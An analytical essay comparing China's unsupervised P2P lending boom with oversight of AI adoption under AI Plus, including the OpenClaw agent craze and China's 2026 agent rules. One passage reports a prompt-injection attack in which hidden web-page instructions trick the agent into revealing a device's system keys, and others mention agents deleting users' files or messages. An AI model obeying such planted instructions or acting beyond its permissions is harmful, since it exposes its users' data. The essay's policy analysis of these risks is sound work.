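A government can enlarge a boom without starting it. In its 2015 text, the State Council told officials to guide venture capital, private equity and industrial funds into internet finance companies, although the sector still had no supervisor. *Monitoring Fintech Firms* counts 2,652 new platforms in 2015, more than in any other year and nearly two-fifths of all the Chinese platforms in its data. But yearly totals don't show how many of them opened before the premier's speech.

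Official approval probably mattered more to P2P lending than deregulation. Internet Plus promised easier entry to new kinds of business, but P2P founders had never needed a financial licence, so there was little to deregulate. Platforms had much more to gain from looking respectable. Caixin Global's *How P2P Turned Into an ATM for Cash-Strapped Companies* (2018) describes them giving high-profile interviews, spending lavishly on offices and often gaining the implicit backing of local governments.

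The clearest evidence that savers responded to signs of state support comes from platforms that lied about their state ties. Jiang and colleagues identified eleven, all claiming links to China National Nuclear Corporation. These platforms handled about twice as much money and had about three times as many investors as similar platforms in the same province, but most of the advantage disappeared within three weeks after the company denied the links in February 2018.

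Savers were therefore willing to trust a name they had not checked. It is less clear that the State Council's praise for internet finance led them to trust the whole sector in the same way. A platform's claim to be backed by a particular state company implied that someone might pay if the platform failed, while Internet Plus implied at most that the government wanted such platforms to exist. Still, average returns fell from 21.3% in 2013 to 10.5% in 2016 while the number of investors rose from 250,000 to nearly 14 million. People were accepting less compensation for the risk, which fits growing confidence in the sector but also fits the central bank's repeated interest rate cuts in 2014 and 2015.

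Share prices show a similar enthusiasm among investors, but it is hard to tell how much of it policy caused. In May 2015 Shanghai Duolun Industry, a property company, renamed itself Shanghai P2P Financial Information Service. Its shares rose 94% in less than a month, although it never did any P2P business, as the South China Morning Post's *What's in a name?* later reported. The regulator eventually fined its former chairman 3.47 billion yuan for market manipulation, so the rise was not simply a response to policy. Euro2day's *China stocks woo investors with new names* describes a loss-making coal miner whose shares rose 140% after it bought an online gaming company and changed its name. Investors expected government policy to favour technology firms, but in spring 2015 they were also buying almost every other kind of stock.

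More direct evidence that government support can make lending riskier comes from Britain. In March 2014 the British government announced that it would let people hold P2P loans in a tax-free savings account. Li, whose thesis also covers Ezubao, found that the announcement attracted high-risk borrowers and led to losses for lenders. This happened while a financial regulator was already taking charge. A tax break is a more concrete benefit than anything Internet Plus offered Chinese savers, so the effect in China may have differed in size, but the mechanism was plausibly the same.

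### What evidence would separate the two

Provinces and cities published their own Internet Plus plans at different times and presumably promoted internet finance with varying enthusiasm. A researcher could compare how many platforms opened in each place before and after its plan, what returns they offered, and how many later failed. If the campaign mattered, places that promoted internet finance earlier should show a larger boom and more failures per platform than similar places that promoted it later. The number of platforms in the earlier places should not have been growing faster before their plans came out.

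Comparing P2P lending with offline informal lending would also help. Offline lenders served many of the same small firms and attracted savers for the same reasons, but the State Council's plan did not promote them. If P2P lending began to grow faster than offline lending right after March or July 2015, that would be evidence that the campaign contributed to the harm. The stock market crash would confound this comparison less because it would probably have pushed savers towards both.

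The closest published work on Chinese platforms, *Monitoring Fintech Firms*, compares places with stronger and weaker supervision. It uses the October 2016 relocation of Hangzhou's government offices, which moved the local financial regulator about six kilometres. Starting in the second year after the move, platforms that ended up farther from the regulator became more likely to collapse than platforms elsewhere. Platforms that gained a new subway station within a kilometre became less likely to collapse, presumably because inspectors could reach them more easily. Among the platforms that collapsed, those farther from the regulator were more likely to have involved fraud and less likely to have closed in an orderly way.

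The effect of distance also weakened after August 2016, when the national rules made local financial authorities responsible for the platforms. This suggests naming a supervisor changed how officials behaved, although the nationwide crackdown was under way by then and collapses were rising everywhere.

The effect of distance is much smaller than the paper's headline figure of 10.2%, which seems to come from an arithmetic error. With the estimated marginal effect of 0.011, 10% more distance raises the yearly chance of collapse by about 0.1 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 26.6%. Doubling the distance would add less than one point. Distance is a crude measure of supervision, so the direction of the result is more informative than its size, and the small effect doesn't mean that supervision mattered little.

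My best guess is that Internet Plus played a modest part in causing the harm, though the evidence doesn't allow much precision. The boom would very likely have happened without the campaign, which probably made it somewhat larger in 2015 and 2016 and may have prolonged official tolerance by some months. The permissive policy that began around 2013 deserves more of the blame, because officials knew of problems then and chose to wait.

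### P2P lending with a regulator in charge

Britain had P2P lending before China did. Its first platform, Zopa, opened in 2005. Until 2014 platforms needed only a consumer credit licence. According to Chen, Deakin and colleagues, the Office of Fair Trading ran a basic fitness test before granting one and did not continuously supervise platforms afterwards. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) took over in April 2014. To get its authorisation, platforms needed adequate resources and a suitable business model. They also had to keep customers' money safe.

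The capital rules required a platform with £3 billion of loans to hold only about £1.9 million of its own money, or 0.06%. This was defensible as long as investors bore the losses on their own loans and understood that they did. The FCA could then concentrate on honest selling and on making sure that someone would keep collecting repayments if the platform closed.

British platforms still failed, and the FCA has admitted mistakes in two cases. One was Collateral, which collapsed in 2018. FX News Group's *FCA apologises to Collateral investors* reports that the FCA's public register had contained incorrect information about the firm, and that the FCA did not alert investors when it found out. The FCA blamed fraud for the losses but accepted that it "could have acted faster", and offered investors £500 each for distress. A court convicted Andrew Currie, one of the two men behind the fraud,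 in 2023. In January 2026 the FCA obtained an order for Currie to pay £265,523.96, all that the court thought was still recoverable.

Lendy, which lent against property, failed in May 2019 with £160 million in outstanding loans, about £90 million of it in default, according to Landlords Guild's *P2P Investors Holding £160m in Loans as Lender Collapses*. The FCA had put Lendy on a watch list around the start of that year. FundingSecure, a pawnbroker and property lender, failed that October. Nearly 3,500 customers had about £80 million in 486 of its loans, according to Retail Banker International's *UK based P2P lender Funding Secure enters administration*.

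By April 2025 FundingSecure's administrators had collected £53.7 million from borrowers, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *FCA apologises for failures around FundingSecure authorisation* (2025). That is about two-thirds of what customers had invested, before deducting the administrators' costs. The FCA apologised for not doing more when it assessed the firm's application, but denied that its actions had caused the losses. Authorisation can do harm if the regulator's checks are weak, because investors reasonably take it as a sign that someone has looked at the firm.

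The complaints have continued. The Complaints Commissioner (2026) records that in January 2026 an investor in MoneyThing, which failed in 2020, alleged that the FCA had not enforced its capital requirement. The FCA has also used its powers earlier in a firm's decline. In April 2025 it restricted the assets and activities of Fund Ourselves, a high-cost lender with a small P2P business, before the firm went into administration (FCA, *Fund Ourselves Limited enters administration*).

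Lendy and FundingSecure together had about £240 million in loans when they failed, roughly 5% of what British platforms lent in 2018. Chinese platforms had left more than 800 billion yuan unpaid by mid-2020, around half of what they lent in 2018. The comparison is rough because it leaves out the smaller British failures, and the Chinese total probably includes loans that borrowers later repaid, but the gap is too large for these problems to close. British investors lost money on individual firms, and most of the sector kept operating.

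The FCA began consulting on tougher rules in 2016 and published them in June 2019, shortly after Lendy failed, as Financial Reporter's *Regulated peer-to-peer firm enters administration* notes. The CBRC wrote its rules in less time, but British platforms already had a supervisor and some enforceable duties in the meantime.

American regulators acted much earlier in the market's growth. In November 2008 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered Prosper, a leading platform, to stop selling its loan notes to the public until it had registered them. Registration was so expensive that only Prosper and LendingClub survived as large platforms for ordinary savers, and institutions came to provide most of the money. Jiang and colleagues report that only three of about 200 American platforms had closed by early 2018, compared with more than 60% of Chinese ones. The American market was safer,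 but it had less competition and gave small savers less access, so firm regulation can also produce concentration.

### American health records: a fast campaign with a certificate

The United States ran a diffusion campaign for electronic health records. Under the HITECH Act of 2009, the federal government spent more than $35 billion paying hospitals and doctors to adopt them, and from 2015 it cut Medicare payments to those who had not. The share of general hospitals with at least a basic system rose from about 9% in 2008 to 84% by 2015.

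Unlike Internet Plus, this campaign excluded some institutions, which makes its effect much easier to measure. Psychiatric, rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals could not claim the payments. Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha compared the two groups in *HITECH Act Drove Large Gains In Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* (2017). Adoption among eligible hospitals rose by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments began and 14.2 points a year afterwards. Among ineligible hospitals, it rose by 0.1 and then 3.3 points a year. The campaign therefore added about 8 points a year beyond the general trend.

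Hospitals could claim the money only if they used certified software and used it for specified tasks, such as prescribing electronically. The government set up the certification scheme before it made the first payments in 2011. The State Council did not tie the adoption of internet finance to a check like this.

The evidence on patient safety is mixed but mostly favourable. Lin, Jha and Adler-Milstein found in 2018 that hospitals with more electronic functions had slightly higher death rates at first, but the rates fell as the systems matured. Classen and colleagues (2020) reported on a test in which hospitals entered dangerous medication orders for imaginary patients to see whether their software would flag them. The average hospital's software caught 54% of the problems in 2009 and 66% in 2018, so about a third still got through after almost a decade of subsidised adoption.

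Certification itself could fail. In May 2017 eClinicalWorks, one of the largest vendors of health records software, agreed to pay $155 million to settle claims that it had obtained its certificate dishonestly. Certified software had to be able to retrieve any drug code from a standard database. The Justice Department alleged that the company had typed only the 16 codes required for the test into its software. The certifiers missed this, but a technician who had worked with the software in New York City found it and brought the case as a whistleblower.

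The vendor knew what the test would contain, so passing it proved very little. Under HITECH, nobody had a strong duty to check how the software behaved in hospitals afterwards either, and the false certificate lasted for years. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government, recommended an independent federal body to investigate deaths and injuries linked to health software, much as crash investigators do for aircraft, but Congress did not create one.

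### High-speed rail before and after Wenzhou

China's high-speed railway was entirely a state project. It was more a construction programme than a diffusion campaign, but it is still a test of whether state leadership and speed are dangerous in themselves. The first line to run at 350 kilometres an hour opened in 2008, and within about three years China had the longest high-speed network in the world.

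On 23 July 2011 lightning damaged signalling equipment near Wenzhou. The equipment wrongly showed a section of track as clear, and one train ran into the back of another on a viaduct, killing 40 people. That December, government investigators blamed serious design flaws and the railway ministry's lax checks before the equipment went into use. They recommended punishment for 54 officials.

The government cut top speeds from 350 to 300 kilometres an hour, suspended approval of new lines and ordered safety inspections across the network. The correction was abrupt but limited and reversible. Trains kept running and construction resumed. In 2013 the government abolished the railway ministry, which had built the lines, run the trains and policed their safety. It gave operations to a state company and safety to a separate regulator. Trains between Beijing and Shanghai returned to 350 kilometres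 an hour in 2017.

By the end of 2023 the network had grown to about 45,000 kilometres, several times its length in 2011, and no later accident on it had killed nearly as many people as the Wenzhou crash. In June 2022 a high-speed train hit a landslide in Guizhou province and the driver died. Outsiders can't easily learn about near misses on a state railway, so the network may be somewhat less safe than its record suggests, but a crash with many deaths would be very hard to hide.

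### Which feature goes with harm

| Case | State push | Growth | Legal status | Who could stop it | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese P2P lending | Encouragement | Very fast | Unclear until 2016 | No specific supervisor until 2015 | Over 800 billion yuan unpaid |
| British P2P lending | Tax break | Fast | Mostly clear from 2014 | FCA | Losses at several platforms |
| American P2P lending | None | Slower after 2008 | Clear from 2008 | SEC | Few failures, few platforms |
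| American health records | Over $35 billion | Fast | Clear | Certifiers, with weak checks after sale | Some unsafe software, one large false certificate |
| Chinese high-speed rail | State built and run | Very fast | Clear | Railway ministry, which also ran the trains | 40 deaths in 2011, far fewer since |

Speed is a likelier cause of the harm than state leadership. The American government pushed health records harder than the State Council ever pushed P2P lending, and the Chinese state owned the railway outright, yet neither ended in a general collapse as P2P lending did. Haste probably contributed to the faulty signals at Wenzhou and to the weak testing of health software. But the railway kept growing quickly after 2011 with a much better safety record, so speed seems to do the most damage when nobody is checking the work.

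The effect of unclear legal status is harder to separate from that of having no supervisor, because Chinese P2P lending had both problems at once. Collateral is a small British example of the same combination, since the register was wrong and the FCA was slow to say so. Clear rules didn't prevent trouble elsewhere. The railway ministry had full legal authority over the signals but approved them anyway because it was also responsible for opening lines on time.

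The explanation that best fits the cases is therefore the absence of a supervisor that could stop a product and had no strong reason to let it continue. Five cases, none of them chosen at random, can't establish this, and they also differ in how quickly failures become visible, which matters nearly as much. A train crash is visible within minutes and helps investigators find the faulty part. A bad loan covered by a guarantee, or software that recognises only the 16 drug codes in its test, can seem sound for years. The FCA had the power to stop Lendy but acted only after more than half of Lendy's loans were in default.

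## Whether oversight lags again under AI Plus

China had binding rules for public AI services two years before it launched AI Plus, whereas no agency was responsible for peer-to-peer (P2P) lenders when Internet Plus began. These early rules are the strongest reason to expect a better outcome this time. But they deal mainly with what online services show the public, and AI Plus aims to bring AI into factories, clinics and city halls.

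### Rules that came before the chatbots

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, wrote the main rules with other ministries. Rules on recommendation algorithms, which choose the videos, products or delivery jobs a person sees, took effect in March 2022. Companies must file details of any algorithms that can sway public opinion with the CAC, and users can turn off personalised recommendations. Since January 2023, further rules have required providers to label realistic synthetic images, voices and video.

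The rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023, eight and a half months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Until then Chinese companies could not offer chatbots to the general public. The search company Baidu unveiled Ernie Bot in March 2023 but limited it to invited testers and business customers. It opened the chatbot to everyone on 31 August, 16 days after the rules took effect, and several competitors did the same that day. The oversight lag for public chatbots in China was therefore slightly negative, compared with about three years for P2P lending.

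The CAC could move quickly because its existing legal powers over online content had settled the naming stage before the product existed. It was also dealing with a harm that China's leaders dread. A chatbot that insults the Communist Party causes trouble the same day, while a bad P2P loan could look sound for a year. The 2023 hold is therefore good evidence that Chinese regulators can get ahead of a product, but weaker evidence that they will do so when the likely victims are patients or small investors.

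Chinese companies lost months by waiting, while foreign rivals learned from millions of users. The CAC also softened its demands. Its April 2023 draft would have required everything a chatbot generated to be true and accurate, which no provider could promise. By August it was asking instead for effective measures to improve accuracy.

### What the rules check and what they miss

Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that, under China's generative AI rules, a provider must register its model and pass a security assessment before release if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The provider must show that the model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, respects people's rights and is adequately transparent and reliable. A recommended national standard of April 2025 turns these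 aims into tests covering 31 categories of risk. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Chinese AI regulation mainly targets harmful content and security breaches, but think regulators could extend the same system to more severe risks.

The generative AI rules do not apply to a company or institution that uses the technology without offering it to the public. A steelworks that lets a model adjust its furnaces is therefore exempt from them, and AI Plus is trying to win over users of this kind. Factories and hospitals still have their own supervisors, and software that diagnoses disease needs a medical-device licence, whereas P2P platforms had no comparable oversight. But an inspector who knows furnaces may have no procedure for checking the model that controls one.

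The assessment also focuses on a model's answers, but much of the danger in an AI agent comes from the tools and permissions around the model. For example, a registered model could answer every test question properly and still delete a year of messages when its owner connects it to a mailbox and asks it to tidy up.

China addresses AI accidents mostly through guidance. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and updated it a year later. The framework covers loss of human control and help with making weapons, but it is not binding. The committee's emergency guidelines of September 2025 sort incidents into ten types and four levels of severity, and recommend automated monitoring of model inputs and outputs. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese AI companies promised to test their models before release and throughout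 their use. The Cybersecurity Law is binding, and legislators added AI risk monitoring and assessment to it in October 2025, though in general terms.

Officials have noticed the risk. In February 2025 the government listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases in its national emergency plan.

Courts have begun to decide who pays when AI gets something wrong. In a case that Chinese media reported in January 2026, a chatbot gave a user false information about a university and promised 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that the promise did not bind the company, and that the company was not liable because it had not been at fault. A fault standard is reasonable for a chatbot, whose user can check the answer before relying on it. It gives weaker protection when an agent has already acted, because the victim would have to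 work out whether the model's developer, the agent's supplier or the person who set the permissions had been careless.

### Sector plans and the 80% claim

Since August 2025, ministries have turned the AI Plus opinions into plans for individual sectors. The Chinese Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) carry the names of eight agencies, including the CAC and the market regulator, so supervisors had at least a formal part in that plan. There are also plans for transport and recycling. The latest plan, on urban governance, came out on 2 December 2026. According to Xinhua's *China seeks to empower urban governance with AI* (2026), the housing ministry and other authorities want AI models and agents for city management, a network that monitors a city's "vital signs", and pilot cities to test them. They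 also encourage local authorities to bring in venture and private capital.

Wang Ruomeng, an official at the NDRC, the planning agency that coordinates the campaign, told a press conference that AI's overall penetration rate in China's key industries had passed 80%, as Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) reported on 1 December. The figure came without a definition. It does not show that China has met its 70% target for 2027 early, because the target covers smart devices, agents and similar applications, while the new figure covers AI in key industries.

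The number could be consistent with almost any depth of use. Suppose there are ten key industries with 1,000 firms each, and 20 firms in each of nine industries use AI. AI would then have reached 90% of the industries but only 1.8% of the firms.

There are several reasons to doubt that adoption goes deep. In the same Xinhua report, Zhu Keli, who heads the China Institute of New Economy, says many applications had until recently been stuck as sample projects, and warns schools, hospitals and public bodies against rushing to follow the trend. The government has set up more than 30 national pilot bases to make AI cheaper and easier for firms to apply, which would be an odd priority if most firms already used it seriously. Nikkei Asia's *OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China's local governments* describes a similar situation in an eastern province. An official there said her government had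 pushed the Chinese model DeepSeek hard in early 2025, but a year later staff mostly used a rival, and she named drafting documents as the main convenience. Her province had so little AI industry that it could realistically only add a few more uses.

Shallow adoption gives regulators more time than the 80% headline figure suggests, because an official who drafts letters with a chatbot creates little work for them. But regulators can't plan around that extra time unless they know which of the users counted in that figure are drafting letters and which are using AI to run furnaces.

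### OpenClaw in March 2026

Agents are a harder test for the supervisors. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger put online in November 2025. *'Raise a lobster'* (Gordon, 2026) explains that the user picks a language model to control the agent and connects it to email, files, calendars and messaging apps. The agent then carries out tasks that the user requests by chat. The software's logo is a lobster, and "raising a lobster" became a craze in China within weeks. Nearly 1,000 people queued outside Tencent's headquarters one Friday in March for its engineers to install the agent, and freelancers charged 500 yuan ($72) to do it on site.

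Local governments and central agencies responded in the same week, in opposite ways.

| 2026 | Promotion | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 7–8 March | Shenzhen's Longgang district publishes draft subsidies; Futian district launches an OpenClaw-based agent for government work | |
| 9 March | Wuxi's high-tech zone publishes draft subsidies | *People's Daily* runs a long interview about the dangers of agents |
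| 10 March | Shenzhen's Longhua district offers up to 20 million yuan for key agent projects | The national computer emergency team calls OpenClaw's default settings "extremely fragile" |
| 11 March | | The industry ministry's vulnerability database issues security guidance; news breaks of restrictions at state bodies |
| 13 March | | A public security ministry centre warns that many installations are exposed to the internet |
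| 14 March | Longgang holds an OpenClaw conference with free installation | |

Longgang District Government's *深圳市龙岗区支持OpenClaw&OPC发展的若干措施*, a consultation draft, would refund up to 40% of what a company spends on buying or building OpenClaw agents, to a maximum of 2 million yuan a year. It would also pay 30% of the cost of chosen showcase projects, up to 1 million yuan, in fields that include government services and medicine, and cut 30% off the price of "lobster boxes", storage devices that come with the agent ready to run. None of the ten measures mentions a security check, although the district would remove personal details from the public data it opened to developers. The draft, released on 7 March according to Longgang Media Convergence Group's *Longgang helps global AI developers launch at 'zero cost'* (2026), left the starting date blank.

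Other places quickly copied the idea. In *China's OpenClaw push*, Cheng (2026) counts six districts that released drafts with nearly identical tools within a single week. Shenzhen Daily's *Longhua unveils draft policy to accelerate AI agent industry* (2026) reports another, which makes at least seven. Wuxi's plan included some compliance measures, so not every district ignored the risks. Cheng also noticed that districts, which had once competed for firms and jobs, were starting to compete over how many agents ran on their territory and how much computing power they used. A district that competes on the number of agents gains from each additional one, whether or not it is safe.

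The link to the national campaign is more direct than it was in P2P lending. Reuters reported that local governments all presented their subsidies as a way of carrying out AI Plus. The official who spoke to Nikkei Asia described the pressure, saying "you have to talk about AI all the time" or you may look as if you are lagging behind. Still, the campaign didn't start this boom. A foreign hobby project became popular by itself, companies such as Tencent and Alibaba rushed out one-click versions, and officials then offered money.

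The central restrictions on OpenClaw fell short of a general ban. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) reports that some state employees could no longer install the agent on office computers or on phones using the company network. Others needed approval first, and those who had already installed it had to report it for a security check. A person at one government agency told Reuters that colleagues there had only been advised against it. These notices protected the state's own computers and data, while private firms and households received advice. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reports that the vulnerability database told users to run the latest official version, grant as few permissions as possible and keep the agent off the open internet. China Daily's *Guidelines released to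 curb OpenClaw security risks* adds that individuals should install it only on a separate device or in an isolated environment, which few of the people queuing outside Tencent probably had.

Even the central government sent conflicting signals. While some agencies were warning people off OpenClaw, a state-backed supercomputing platform offered each of its users 10 million free tokens (the units of text a model processes), according to China Policy's *China's OpenClaw boom*. In Shenzhen, Futian's agent was reviewing health permit applications. China Daily's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026) reports that it could check seven types of document within minutes, a job that used to take up to a working day, and that staff used its opinions for reference. This design is fairly cautious because a person still makes the decision.

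Chinese regulators usually respond to new technologies extremely fast, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China said at the time, but the adoption of agents was still outpacing them. The emergency team's alert came about four months after OpenClaw's release and roughly one month into the Chinese craze. *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the team warned of a specific attack, in which an attacker could hide instructions in a web page and trick the agent into revealing a device's system keys. The P2P regulator, by contrast, knew little in 2015 about what the platforms did with savers' money.

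The craze then faded, though not because of the regulators. The software was hard to set up and the tokens were expensive. By April some of the people who had charged to install OpenClaw were charging to remove it or to recover files it had deleted, according to a column in the Taipei Times (2026). Capelouto (2026) reports in *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* that by September more copies were running in the United States than in China. Tencent is closing its own assistant, QClaw, on 24 December, according to TechNode's *Tencent's QClaw to stop operating on December 24* (2026). One product's decline doesn't mean that agents have failed, but it spared the authorities from having to decide whether to stop a product that millions of people relied on.

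### The May opinions on agents

On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry issued joint opinions on AI agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes a full translation. The three agencies want developers to sort an agent's decisions into three levels:

- decisions that only the user may make
- decisions that the agent may make once the user has authorised them
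- decisions that the agent may make by itself

For example, an agent that arranges business trips might look up train times by itself, buy a ticket if it costs less than a limit the user has set, and leave any contract for the user to sign. The agencies add that users must keep the right to know the agent's decisions and the final say over them, and that the agent must stay within its authorisation.

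The scheme is sensible, but the agencies did not specify which acts belong to which level. A developer still has to guess whether deleting a file or emailing a customer needs permission each time. The "final say" also depends on timing, since a user can cancel a train ticket after the agent has bought it but cannot take back an email that has exposed a client's data.

The agencies also divide agents by where people use them. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the CAC and the sector's own regulator are to decide which uses to allow. They are also to apply filing (giving the regulator details of the product), testing against security standards, and recall (withdrawing or repairing a product already in use). For lower-risk uses the agencies rely on developers' self-assessments, reporting, platforms' own rules and industry self-regulation.

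The agencies name office work as an example of lower risk, but two months earlier the central government had restricted OpenClaw on office computers. An agent that sorts email at a bank is doing office work in a sensitive sector, so it could be classed as either lower or higher risk. Recall also has a gap, because a regulator could order Tencent to withdraw an agent it hosts, but nobody can recall the copies of OpenClaw, which is open-source, from private laptops.

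None of this is law yet. Chinese ministries usually issue binding rules as "measures" or "provisions", with numbered articles and duties. In the agent opinions, the three agencies mostly undertake to study, explore, encourage and improve. The passage on filing, testing and recall directs regulators to act in line with existing laws and standards, so a company's legal duty has to come from outside the opinions. In China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, Wang Xinrui, a lawyer at Shihui Partners, reads the text as a supporting document for AI Plus, aimed at governments, state firms and large platforms, with legislation to follow.

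The binding AI measures that took effect on 15 July 2026 are separate from the agent opinions. Five agencies issued them to regulate human-like AI services, as Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reports. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they cover AI companions and virtual relationships, and require safety assessments, steps against addiction, and extra protection for children and the elderly. They do not cover an agent that pays invoices, because it offers no emotional relationship.

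The companion measures show that the CAC can produce a binding rule in under seven months. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, records that the measures went out for consultation on 27 December 2025, that the agencies adopted them on 10 April, and that they took effect 200 days after the draft. For agents, the CAC chose to issue opinions instead, probably because companions raise familiar worries about content and children, while agents are central to the adoption target.

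The opinions promote agents as much as they restrain them. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) notes that they set out 19 uses for agents, from scientific research to social governance. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official mentions privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control, but also presents the opinions as a concrete step in carrying out AI Plus and repeats its 70% target. The 2015 opinions on internet finance had the same two aims. Geopolitechs sums up the Chinese approach to agents as "deploy first, govern along the way", which is close to a definition of deployment-first.

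A general AI law remains some way off. In its 2026 legislative plan, the State Council called for faster work on AI legislation. The justice minister promised in the spring to speed up research on it, and in November Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC promised the same for a "basic, comprehensive" law, along with rules for data, computing power and important uses. Caixin reported that China still had no national AI law at the time. A law could fill the gap on agents, but it could also disappoint. The E-Commerce Law took five years, and companies successfully lobbied to weaken it.

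### Comparing the two lags

The table sets the four stages for agents beside those for P2P lending.

| Stage | P2P lending | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 2013–14, with little grasp of how platforms worked | By March 2026, with specific technical warnings |
| Naming | July 2015 | Partly, in May 2026: the CAC with each sector's regulator |
| Rule-writing | August 2016 | Existing content, data and cybersecurity law applies; specific duties left to later rules |
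| Enforcing | Crackdown from April 2016, checklist in August 2018 | Restrictions on state bodies from March 2026 |

The early stages of oversight went much faster this time. Regulators took about two years from the first clear signs of trouble to name a supervisor for P2P lending. For AI agents, they took about two months to go from the March warnings to the May opinions, although the opinions only outline how the work is divided.

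It is too early to compare the later stages. The P2P regulator took 13 months from its appointment to publish binding rules, and at that pace regulators would publish rules for agents in June 2027. If wide use of agents began in February 2026, a lag as long as P2P lending's would last until early 2029. Oversight of agents is therefore lagging again under AI Plus at present, but the lag could still prove short.

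Measuring regulatory lag in months may be misleading, however, because AI products can change faster than P2P platforms did. A P2P rule from 2016 still described the industry in 2018, but OpenClaw went from being a craze in China to being outdated in about six months. A rule that takes 13 months to write could miss two such products. This favours rules about permissions and records, which apply to any agent, over rules about a particular design.

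Two resemblances remain despite the difference in speed. First, during the P2P boom, officials relied on a private website to count the platforms. In the May opinions, the agencies only propose to "explore" a registration platform for agents, so they cannot yet say how many agents work in hospitals or banks. Second, the agencies in charge have reasons to let agents spread. The NDRC coordinates AI Plus, announces the adoption figures, signed the agent opinions and speaks for the government on the coming law. The CAC is more independent of the target, but it signed the same document and cites the same 70%.

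### Adoption drives outside China

Other governments are also promoting AI while some of their rules are late. In October 2025 the European Commission launched its Apply AI Strategy, with about €1 billion to spread AI through sectors such as health care, energy and manufacturing. The following month it proposed postponing the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. These rules had been due to apply from August 2026, and the proposal would delay them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were not ready.

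The EU has therefore finished the stage where China is slowest, since it has a binding law that covers what AI is used for, but it is stuck on the next one. The delay matters most for an adoption campaign because it postpones the rules for the employers, banks and hospitals that the strategy wants to use AI. Duties on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models already apply. Zhang and colleagues explain that the voluntary code for complying with these duties gives companies two days to report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

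The case for waiting is stronger than it was for P2P lending. European firms already know what the law will demand, and data protection, product safety and employment law apply in the meantime. Forcing companies to comply before the standards exist could also repeat the failure of China's P2P registration system. But during the delay, firms may install systems that they would later have to rebuild, and then lobby for another delay.

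The EU does have a better count of its users. Its statistics office counts firms with ten or more employees that use at least one AI technology from a fixed list. The share was 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. That is well below China's 80%, but supervisors know what it measures and can track it over time. The figure still doesn't distinguish a firm that uses AI to translate emails from one that uses it to screen job applicants.

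The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a "try-first" culture across American industry, and the following month OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to supply their assistants to federal agencies for $1. In April 2025 the White House budget office had told agencies to remove barriers to AI, but it also gave them a year to test and assess systems with a major effect on people's rights or safety, and told them to stop using any that fell short. Agencies can grant waivers, so the rule's strength depends on how often they do. The rule covers only the government, and private hospitals and lenders have no equivalent duty.

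State laws apply to the companies that build the most advanced models. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report an imminent danger of death or serious injury within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. Neither law does much about a badly configured agent in an accountant's office, the kind of problem that OpenClaw created in China.

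South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, supports the AI industry while placing duties on companies whose AI has a high impact on people's lives. The government promised not to fine anyone for at least a year, which gives firms and officials time to learn, but companies already have to read the rules and work out whether they are covered. This approach will fail if the government keeps extending the grace period, or ends it before the ministry has people who can check the systems.

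## What risk could build up as AI is deployed

On China's peer-to-peer (P2P) lending platforms, the risk that built up was unpaid loans. AI has no single equivalent, but five things could play the same role to different degrees.

| What could build up | Who would lose | Does anyone measure it? | What would make it fall due everywhere at once | Observed so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access rights left standing with agents | Account owners and the people whose data they hold | No public count | Theft of shared keys, or one attack that works on every copy of an agent | Data theft through one AI chat agent in 2025 |
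| Decisions based on output nobody checked | Patients, borrowers, job applicants | Hardly | Discovery that a popular model gets one kind of case wrong | Fast adoption with little published testing, but no count of injuries |
| Many institutions using the same few models or cloud services | Their customers, then the institutions | Financial regulators have started | An outage, a bad update or an attack on a supplier | Shared errors in tests |
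| Skills and manual fallbacks that lapse | Anyone who needs the service during a failure | Rarely | Any of the failures above, or a sudden ban | One study of doctors, one robotaxi stoppage |
| Computing centres and start-ups with too few customers | Local governments, lenders, investors | Partly | The end of subsidies or credit | Idle centres in 2025 |

The last candidate consists largely of borrowed or invested money, while the other four are more like neglected maintenance.

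### Permissions that outlive the task

An AI agent can read a mailbox or change a database only if somebody has given it access, usually through a digital key that works until someone cancels it. Cancelling a key takes effort, and leaving it in place costs nothing until somebody abuses it. Suppose that each of a firm's 200 employees connects an agent to one more account every month, and that between them they cancel 5% of the old permissions each month:

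permissions this month = 0.95 × permissions last month + 200

After a year the firm has about 1,840 active permissions, and the number is rising towards 4,000. Nobody has a reason to check them because nothing has broken.

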